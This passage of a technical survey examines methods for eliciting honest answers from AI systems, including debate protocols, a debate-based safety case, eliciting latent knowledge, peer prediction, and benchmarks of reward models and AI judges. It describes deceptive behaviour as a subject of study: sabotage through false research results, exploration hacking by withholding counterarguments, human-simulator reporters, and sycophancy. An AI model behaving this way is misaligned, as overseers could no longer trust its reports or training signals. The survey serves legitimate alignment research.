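An honest critic in this theorem can predict human judgements accurately. Suppose instead that the critic wrongly objects to one true step in 1,000, and that the only false step comes after 5,000 true ones. The critic reaches the false step without a mistaken objection less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge nearly always checks a true step and the false claim survives.

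The method covers only problems that have a complete, human-checkable argument of manageable length. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, reasoning that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long once every step is in a form people can judge. Designers therefore still want debates that explore only a small part of the full argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) replace the proposer with a "prover" and the critic with an "estimator". The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, whereas the critic had to find the flaw. The current version corrects a wrongly defined condition in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

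The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. The more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer, the larger the prover's expected starting reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
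3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim. The prover gains if the probability has moved in the direction it predicted and loses if it has moved the other way.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. After d rounds of this, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities for a final check.

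Suppose a false claim rests on 20 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give the main claim a very low probability and each subclaim 95%, because it knows only that one of the 20 is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover has almost nothing to gain from challenging them. In an ordinary recursive debate, the argument for the false claim would usually win.

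The method's weakness is that an estimator can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that needs all 20 subclaims to be true has ρ = 20. A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies agree has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

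The main theorem has two halves. If the prover knows the right answers and has a stable argument, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average against any estimator. And for every prover, some estimator holds its average score to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The error η can be as small as one likes, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for 10 subclaims. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but it builds the estimator from the true answers, so training has to find one another way.

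A false argument, stable or unstable, loses on average to a good enough estimator. A true argument may also lose if it is unstable, in which case the method rejects a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error.

### How much imperfect play the theorem allows

The estimator in the second half of the theorem depends on the prover it faces. The paper therefore uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the follower (the estimator) replies as well as it can. In an α-approximate equilibrium, the estimator's reply always scores within α points of its best reply, and the prover scores within α points of the best it could get against such replies.

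Let w be the share of questions the prover answers wrongly, and let R = 1/ρ^(d+1). The paper's second theorem then follows in four steps.

1. Some estimator would hold this prover to (1 − w)R + η points.
2. The actual estimator may be α points worse, so the prover gets at most (1 − w)R + η + α.
3. An honest prover would get at least (1 − 2ε)R. The 2ε allows for rare questions where the prover doesn't know the answers or has no stable argument. Each of these two failures may affect at most εR of the questions, and the proof allows for a loss of about one point each time.
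4. The actual prover is within α of its best score, so it gets at least (1 − 2ε)R − α.

The lower limit on the prover's score can't exceed the upper one, so

(1 − 2ε)R − α ≤ (1 − w)R + η + α

and therefore

w ≤ 2ε + ρ^(d+1) × (η + 2α)

This is the bound in the paper's appendix. The theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires α < η, so the three terms add up to less than 5ε. The bound covers only wrong answers, but a prover that knows the truth and answers wrongly is also being dishonest.

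This is a near-optimum guarantee, but the permitted distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially as debates get deeper, as the table shows for ρ = 4. The middle column assumes that both players are within 0.001 points of their best and ignores the other two sources of error. The last column gives the α needed to keep the wrong share below 5%, which corresponds to ε = 1%.

| Depth d | ρ^(d+1) | Wrong answers allowed at α = 0.001 | α required for under 5% wrong |
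|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3.2% | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 64 | 12.8% | 0.00016 |
| 3 | 256 | 51.2% | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 1,024 | no limit | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 4,194,304 | no limit | 0.000000002 |

At depth 4, the theorem guarantees nothing for an α of 0.001, even though that would be an impressive result for a training run, since the final check alone can be worth up to a full point. A model that misses the required α may still be honest, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

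Exceptions must become rarer too. At depth 3, the honest prover may lack the right answers on at most 39 questions in a million, and a stable argument on at most another 39. The estimator also has to grow. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 divides η by 4, which multiplies the paper's limit on the estimator's size by about 28.

The method saves no work on some arguments. A calculation with a million steps can be halved about 20 times before only single steps remain. Both halves must be correct each time, so ρ = 2 and ρ^d is about 2^20, or roughly a million, which is the number of steps in the calculation. The method saves work only when each conclusion has more supporting evidence than it needs.

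### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate for the same kind of problem. On every question that has a suitable argument, honesty is a dominant strategy in its protocol, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

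The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then calculates how easily a few false subclaims could overturn the conclusion. This measure, called fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. If it exceeds a fixed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from that calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. After d rounds, a person checks the last subclaim.

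Suppose the proposer claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If most papers actually don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 listed papers are false examples. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random finds a false one at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. For an exact two-thirds majority of a very large number of papers, the figure is one in four:

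(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the proposer lists only 50 supporting papers, a single false one overturns the majority, and a random check may find it only 2% of the time. The sensitivity is 50, so with a limit of 4 the proposer loses immediately, even if all 50 papers support the conclusion.

Over d rounds, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. At ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is one run in 1,024, so a liar could win 99.9% of single runs. The guarantee becomes useful when the debate is repeated, since about 4,700 runs catch the lie with 99% probability. Each run needs one human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and doesn't know how people reach them. With a 1% error rate, any such protocol needs at least about 1,000 judgements for an argument that is this sensitive at every step.

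Repetition also makes the protocol more tolerant of imperfect proposers. Suppose the critic follows the rules, and a proposer wins all but a fraction α of its debates. With single runs, the upper bound on its share of wrong answers is α × ρ^d. At α = 0.001 and depth 5, this bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If each debate consists of 4,700 runs and the proposer must survive them all, at most about 0.1% of its answers can be wrong. This requires thousands of judgements per question, and the result still depends on the critic following the rules.

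### Why dominance is not a total order

Dominance compares one prescribed honest strategy with every alternative. It doesn't rank the alternatives against each other, and some of them are honest too.

Suppose 70 of the 99 papers support the conclusion. An honest proposer who follows the prescribed strategy lists all 70 and always wins. Another honest proposer might argue from 20 true conditions that must all hold. The sensitivity of that argument is 20, so this proposer always loses. A deceptive proposer might list 69 of the supporting papers and one that it knows doesn't support the conclusion. A single random check misses the false example 69 times out of 70, so this proposer wins 98.6% of the time. The best score still goes to an honest argument, but the deceptive argument outscores the other honest one.

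The top score can also go to a deceptive argument if no honest argument is stable enough. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, and the only way to argue about it is to count papers. A proposer that honestly lists the 50 loses at once. If it adds 16 false examples to reach 66, it passes the sensitivity test and wins 76% of single runs. A similar list for the false conclusion wins 74%. Each dishonest list has less than a 1% chance of winning all 17 runs, but the honest list never wins. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a stable honest argument.

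The proposer can also lose the debate through an honest mistake. If it sincerely misreads a paper and the critic happens to pick that paper, the judge sees only that the claim is false.

### From theorems to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need beyond the theorems. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

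- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
- Near any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at no more than a known rate.
- The error rate stays low after deployment.
- The company can tolerate errors at that rate.

The first claim is hard to establish because a training run can stop improving far from the equilibrium. The α in the prover-estimator theorem counts every possible improvement, including those that training never finds. A model might avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. A critic could do this by never using a good counterargument.

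Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's score hardly falls, the critic was probably close to its best reply. But this test can miss a counterargument that the critic never tries. They say they do not yet know how to get reliable guarantees about exploration, and that nobody could currently make a strong safety case from their sketch.

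For the third claim, they propose to keep training the agent while it works. Debates would assess all its answers and actions, and the developer would regularly retrain it with the same rewards. This addresses the risk that the agent behaves differently when it meets new kinds of tasks. Any research paper it produces would also have to pass several debates in a row.

The fourth claim limits where the company can use the agent. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre without outside connections, which the company then resets. The authors assume the worst about the remaining errors, including that the agent may coordinate them.

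Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions before the next reset, and 200 coordinated bad ones could cause unacceptable harm. The error rate must then stay below 2%. For the prover-estimator theorem to guarantee this at ρ = 4 and depth 3, both players must score within about 0.000016 points of their best.

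## Scoring answers that nobody can check

Debate ends with a claim that a person can check, but some questions have no such claim because the AI system has information that its evaluators cannot observe. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report such information honestly "eliciting latent knowledge". Strictly proper scoring rules do not solve it, because calculating the score requires knowing what actually happened.

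### Two systems with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that footage, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

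The reporter can train only on cases that people understand well enough to label, and two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into ordinary language. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. But if a label is wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

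### When rewarding truth rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are facts, decisions and rewards. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the system observes the fact before deciding, and other arrows show what influences what. In the diagram for their weather reporter, arrows run from sunshine to the weather readings. The system observes the readings and the question. Its reward depends only on the question, the readings and its answer, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. Neither the system nor its developers can observe sunshine, but the system may be able to infer it from the readings.

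In their model, an honest answer is the one that the system considers most probable. It can still be untrue, because the system either lacks information or has a false picture of the world. They illustrate this with football referees who rely on linesmen to spot players offside. A referee might repeat a linesman's rare mistake for lack of information, or might overrule a correct call after wrongly concluding that perfect linesmen have taken bribes.

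Without these two defects, the honest policies of a sufficiently capable system are exactly the truthful ones. This requires that the system's observations determine the right answer with certainty, and that the system earn close to the maximum reward however circumstances change. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, such a system must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Above some level of ability, its model gives the right answer a probability of more than 50%, so its best guess is always correct.

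Rewarding true answers can favour honesty even when an AI system is sometimes wrong. If a referee is rewarded for each correct decision, and an infallible video review checks them all, he does best on average by giving his best guess. But this method requires an evaluator who knows the truth.

### When the evaluator can be wrong

An evaluator who cannot see the truth can only reward the answer that seems most likely. The evaluator's mistakes may do no harm if they are unpredictable, since the system's best guess about the truth can still earn the most reward. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes learnable if the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if training contains learnable mistakes, every system that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. Such a system is an evaluation simulator, their more general term for a human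 simulator.

Suppose the weather developers label 1,000 days as sunny or cloudy, and wrongly assume that cold days are always cloudy. Thirty of the days were cold and sunny, as the system can tell from the readings. An honest system earns 970 points, and an evaluation simulator earns 1,000. If the developers remove those 30 days, every remaining label is correct and both systems earn all 970 points. After training, the honest system will report sunshine on cold, sunny days, and the simulator will report clouds.

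The impossibility theorem generalizes the second case. Its proof compares two objectives, one that rewards the most probable answer and one that rewards whatever the evaluator would say. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal for both, so a training method that depends only on behaviour may produce a system that pursues either. After training, the two objectives reward different answers wherever the evaluator makes a mistake.

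For whole systems, perfect feedback gives only the weakest of the five guarantees. An honest system gets the top score, but a dishonest one ties with it. If the feedback contains mistakes that a system can learn, even that guarantee fails. Here a system can reach the top of the ranking and still be dishonest, whereas the earlier examples went wrong because the optimizer couldn't reach the top.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

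- For all the developers know, training may produce any system that behaves optimally on the training data.
- The reward depends only on whether the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The system and its developers describe the world in terms of the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.

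The last assumption makes the problem easier, since an honest answer is hard even to define if the system's concepts differ from ours. The other assumptions suggest ways to avoid a dishonest result. Evaluators might be right in every situation that matters, or developers might show that training favours honest systems over simulators with the same score. The theorem proves only that a dishonest result is possible, and gives no probability for it.

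Developers could also base feedback on the model's internal workings, for example by using lie detectors that read them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers a contest that drew 197 proposals, many of this kind, and gives counterexamples to the main families. One idea was to penalize a reporter for using too many of the predictor's internal variables. But working out what a person will believe may take fewer variables than working out what is true. Such counterexamples only have to be possible, so they do not show that the methods would fail in practice.

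Another proposal was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding useful information in its choice of words. Peer prediction is similar, but the task is to predict what other systems will answer.

### How peer prediction works

Economists developed peer prediction to reward people for honest answers that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models:

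1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads another participant's answer and estimates this again.
4. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the difference:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

The method repeats this for all pairs of participants and all experts. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it never has to judge who is right.

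Suppose two systems inspect many payment programs. Each finds a fault in half of them, and their findings agree 90% of the time. The expert knows these figures and expects honest answers, except where both systems follow a different rule that the expert has learned.

| How the systems answer | Average score of each |
|---|---|
| Both report their findings | 0.37 |
| One reports its findings, the other the opposite | −1.39 |
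| One reports its findings, the other always says "it works" | −0.51 |
| Both always say "it works" | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of their findings | 0.37 |

When only one system lies, it would gain 1.76 points by becoming honest, so it has the right incentive. But the honest system gets the same low score. If the expert's probabilities are consistent, reading answer A makes answer B more likely by the same factor as reading B makes A more likely. The two answers therefore earn the same score from each other, so the score cannot rank them.

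### What the theorems promise

The first theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, that is, they agree on how likely every combination of findings is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. The average honest score is the mutual information between two participants' findings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting a finding cannot increase that mutual information.

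The proof allows ties, however. In the table, two systems that always report the opposite of what they find score the same as two honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a scoring method without access to the prior cannot always score honesty above an agreed swap of answers. Systems that find faults in 70% of programs and report honestly can produce the same answers as systems that find faults in 30% and report the opposite, so the method must score both groups equally. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a method with access to the prior can score honesty above every other equilibrium when there are only two possible findings.

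Kong and Schoenebeck also give a near-optimum guarantee. Under their mechanism, if all participants use the same strategy in an equilibrium and earn nearly as much as honest participants would, that strategy must be close to honesty or to a consistent swap. They consider swaps unlikely because they require extreme coordination. This argument is weaker for copies of one AI model, which may choose the same swap without communicating.

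Two systems that always say "it works" earn nothing, but neither can gain if it alone changes its answers, because the expert already predicts the other's answer with certainty. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that such uninformative equilibria also exist in markets that use later forecasts to settle earlier ones.

A more serious problem arises when the systems share some other information. Suppose both can read the same test report, which passes half of the programs. If both repeat the report, they always agree and average 0.69 points, nearly twice the honest score. The shared-prior theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each participant has only one private finding to report or distort. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) similarly proves that, under earlier mechanisms, participants who copy an easily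 obtained shared signal can all earn more than they would by reporting careful but imperfect evaluations, even if careful evaluation takes no effort.

Capable systems can all predict what a person would believe, which gives them another shared signal. A group of human simulators might therefore agree more often, and score higher, than a group of honest systems with different private findings. A system also gains nothing by reporting a fault that is unrelated to the other systems' answers.

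Even without a shared signal, participants usually know more than they can report. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), Frongillo, Kash and Monroe study participants who have many degrees of confidence but can only answer yes or no. They find that most of the equilibria in the simpler theory disappear under several well-known mechanisms.

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem drops the shared prior. If participants and experts come at random from the same varied population, honesty is an approximate equilibrium once there are enough of each, so nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. The required number of each is

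16(I + L)/ε × log[(I + L)/ε + (number of possible answers)/δ]

I is the limit on how strongly one answer can predict another, L is the limit on how much the priors differ, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 5% and four possible answers, the guarantee requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The proof refers to a term that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so the real requirement may be higher. The theorem also doesn't show that honesty earns higher rewards than other equilibria.

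### How honest answers rank in experiments

The experiments used far smaller groups. For training, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and told one of them to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from an AI judge with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

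A separate test measured the ranking directly. Two copies of the same model answered each question, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. The table shows how often the honest answer scored higher, across six participant models.

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 70% | 58% |
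| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| SmolLM-360M | 54% | 80% | 70% |

Most results are well above the 50% expected from chance, but even the best combination fails to rank the honest answer higher on about one question in five. The theorem does not explain the successes, since an expert with consistent probabilities would give two answers the same score when each is scored using the other. The ranking must come partly from inconsistencies in real models' estimates.

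Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with AI judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction worked best when the gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 times. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads because it can't answer the question on its own, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback. But the table above doesn't show a clear advantage for weak experts, because Qwen2.5-7B has the highest average.

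Peer prediction was less successful at identifying correct answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. An AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That cannot explain a negative correlation, and it can explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8.

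### When deceivers are in the majority

In groups of four Llama copies with Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When there were two or three deceivers, they scored higher. With a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three.

With the smaller expert, the researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers. The theorem concerns this incentive. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer relies on the ranking within the group, and so did the choice of pairs in the training experiment.

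Peer grading among students shows a similar gap between incentives and rankings. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) used simulations and four semesters of real grades to test whether peer-prediction payments reflect how well students grade each other's work. Most mechanisms measured grading quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic grading. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some mechanisms both more accurate and less vulnerable.

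## Tests of how reward models and AI judges rank honest answers

The pairwise test that Qiu and colleagues used for peer prediction works for any score. Researchers collect two or more answers to the same question, knowing which is more honest or more accurate, and count how often the score ranks that answer first. The score stays fixed, and nobody trains a model on it or searches for answers that exploit it.

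### Pairs and sets of four

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better answer outscores a single rival. Random guessing gets 50%. Best-of-set accuracy is the share of questions on which the best answer outscores every rival in its set. With three rivals, random guessing gets 25%, and a model that misranks even one rival fails the question.

Suppose a score has a pairwise accuracy of 70%, so it misranks an average of 0.9 of the three rivals per question. If it never misranks more than one rival on the same question, it fails 90% of the questions. If it always misranks all three or none, it fails 30%. If its errors are independent, it fails 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

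In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy for 24 reward models and AI judges. Each of their 1,097 items has four answers that differ in style, and each request suits exactly one of them. One request might call for a terse legal definition of armed robbery, and another for a casual explanation for teenagers. The test therefore measures general ranking ability, not a preference for honesty. The last column below gives the share of items on which a scorer ranked all four answers identically under three wordings of the same request.

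| Scorer | Pairwise | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 70% | 49% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 68% | 47% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer separately | 53% | 29% | 42% |

No scorer did better than the first two, which put the right answer first only about half the time. When the Skywork model failed, it ranked an average of about 1.8 of the three rivals above the right answer, so its errors were concentrated on certain questions. Qwen3-235B was just as accurate but usually changed its ranking when the request was reworded.

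Neither measure can establish a total order, because each question tests only one good answer against a few of its possible rivals.

### Factual accuracy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used general benchmark with 1,865 questions in six areas. Its 475 factuality questions each have one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some answers are ordinary model output, while others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two AI judges checked each answer independently, and the researchers kept it only if both gave the same verdict. They also checked some examples themselves. This procedure drops any falsehood that fools only one judge and labels any that fools both as accurate. The benchmark therefore probably contains too few of the persuasive falsehoods that matter most for honesty.

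The benchmark's 102 "ties" questions come closer to testing a total order. Each has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and a reward model is accurate only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. A model also gets credit when the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

| Scorer | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|
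| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.9 |

Even the best scorer put an inaccurate answer first on about one factuality question in eight. Small error rates also compound when every correct answer must outrank every wrong one. Seven correct answers and five wrong ones make 35 pairs, and a scorer that ranks each pair correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, ranks all 35 correctly only 70% of the time.

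The Skywork model had the highest average over all six areas, 84.1%. A year later, it was still the best conventional reward model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). However, the models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models released since may be better judges.

A reward model's score on the benchmark is a good predictor of how well it performs in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated with the models' benchmark scores at 0.87. Benchmark scores correlated much more weakly with training results, as in the experiments by Shang and colleagues.

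### Agreeing with the user

A factually accurate answer is not always honest, so some tests check whether a score favours specific kinds of dishonesty. The best studied is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth.

Sharma and colleagues reported an early version of this problem in 2023. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that optimizing against preference models (reward models trained on people's choices between answers) sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-scoring outputs. Sycophancy can increase in this way even if the top-scoring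 answer is honest.

A sound test should vary the user's stated view, use questions with known answers, and measure agreement separately from correctness, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did all three with five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026). They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model preferred that answer.

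| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3-8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork (Qwen3-0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI (Llama-3.1-8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa, an older model | 63% | 60% |

A reward model that ignored the suggestions would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen AI model is almost perfect when the user's suggestion is correct, but it also sides with the user on most questions where the user is wrong. The second Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, changed a correct ranking to match the user's mistake on nearly a third of the questions. A reward model can therefore pass a pairwise test on neutral questions and still rank the same answers wrongly once the user expresses an opinion.

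Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by finding and deleting a direction in the reward model's activations that corresponds to agreement. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Agreeing with a false statement is only one form of sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models giving advice affirmed users far more than people did. Cheng and colleagues argue that the preference data behind reward models favour answers that spare the user embarrassment.

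### Hedging, length and confidence

An honest system should say so when it is unsure. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others direct. They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four possibilities in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

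All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work with a matching result, in which reward models gave negative scores to statements expressing doubt. The hedged responses in the five-model test still gave an answer, so its results do not show how reward models score a plain "I don't know".

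Length caused errors too. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers of about 180 words with correct answers of either 170 or 480 words. The old DeBERTa model favoured the long correct answers, but several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. These biases could affect both honest answers in the refund example, because the plain one admits that the cause is unknown and the documented one is long.

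In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked which version each reward model preferred. Ideally, a model would prefer high confidence on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and low confidence on the rest. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

Unlike sycophancy, the bias against hedging was fairly easy to reduce by deleting a direction in the activations. Afterward, each model scored direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on the others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

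AI judges can also favour answers that merely look good. The adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of judges, pairs a correct answer with a worse one written to be superficially appealing. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter judge on it in *VERA*. After ordinary training on examples of judging, the judge chose the correct answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Further training on human preferences raised this to 57%. Their own method reached 70% by using the judge's internal activations to estimate which verdicts were unreliable and correcting mistakes among those more strongly. Such judges' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. LLMBar tests whether answers follow instructions, but persuasive deception poses a similar problem for a judge.

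### Judges that contradict themselves

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether AI judges have stable preferences. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and asked 13 models to compare all 15 pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. In the easier version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder one, they all came from a single model, as in best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The table shows how often reversing the order produced a contradictory verdict.

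| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures are not directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders, so they include ordinary disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question before comparing any answers, then use it for every pair. This reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%. At that rate, a judge that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%, so shifting criteria explain only part of the problem.

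Panels of three judges helped less on the harder questions. A panel of strong models contradicted itself on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. For a panel of weaker models, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. When several copies of one model discussed the answers before judging, their consistency fell in three of four comparisons.

Asking a judge to give each answer a numerical score avoids verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, but the scores can rank answers differently than pairwise comparisons do. On the harder questions, no judge's scores agreed with its own pairwise verdicts more than 42% of the time, though tied scores may explain some of the disagreement.

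Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either. A judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, even when that answer is dishonest. In this study, though, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on RewardBench 2 questions.

### Preferences that go in circles

Even a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may not define a ranking. It might prefer the documented refund answer to the deceptive one because it has more evidence, the deceptive answer to the plain one because it sounds more confident, and the plain answer to the documented one because it is shorter. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match them. No answer is then the highest-scoring, and a guarantee that covers only the highest-scoring answer has no meaning.

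In a knockout contest, the winner depends on which two answers are compared first. If the plain and documented answers are compared first, the plain one wins and then loses to the deceptive one. An honest answer wins the contest if either of the other pairs is compared first. A standard reward model fitted to the three verdicts would give all three answers the same score, which would hide the cycle.

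Cycles are harmless if the judge prefers every honest answer to every deceptive one. Each cycle then contains only honest answers or only deceptive ones, because a mixed cycle must include a step where a deceptive answer beats an honest one. An honest answer still wins every knockout that includes one.

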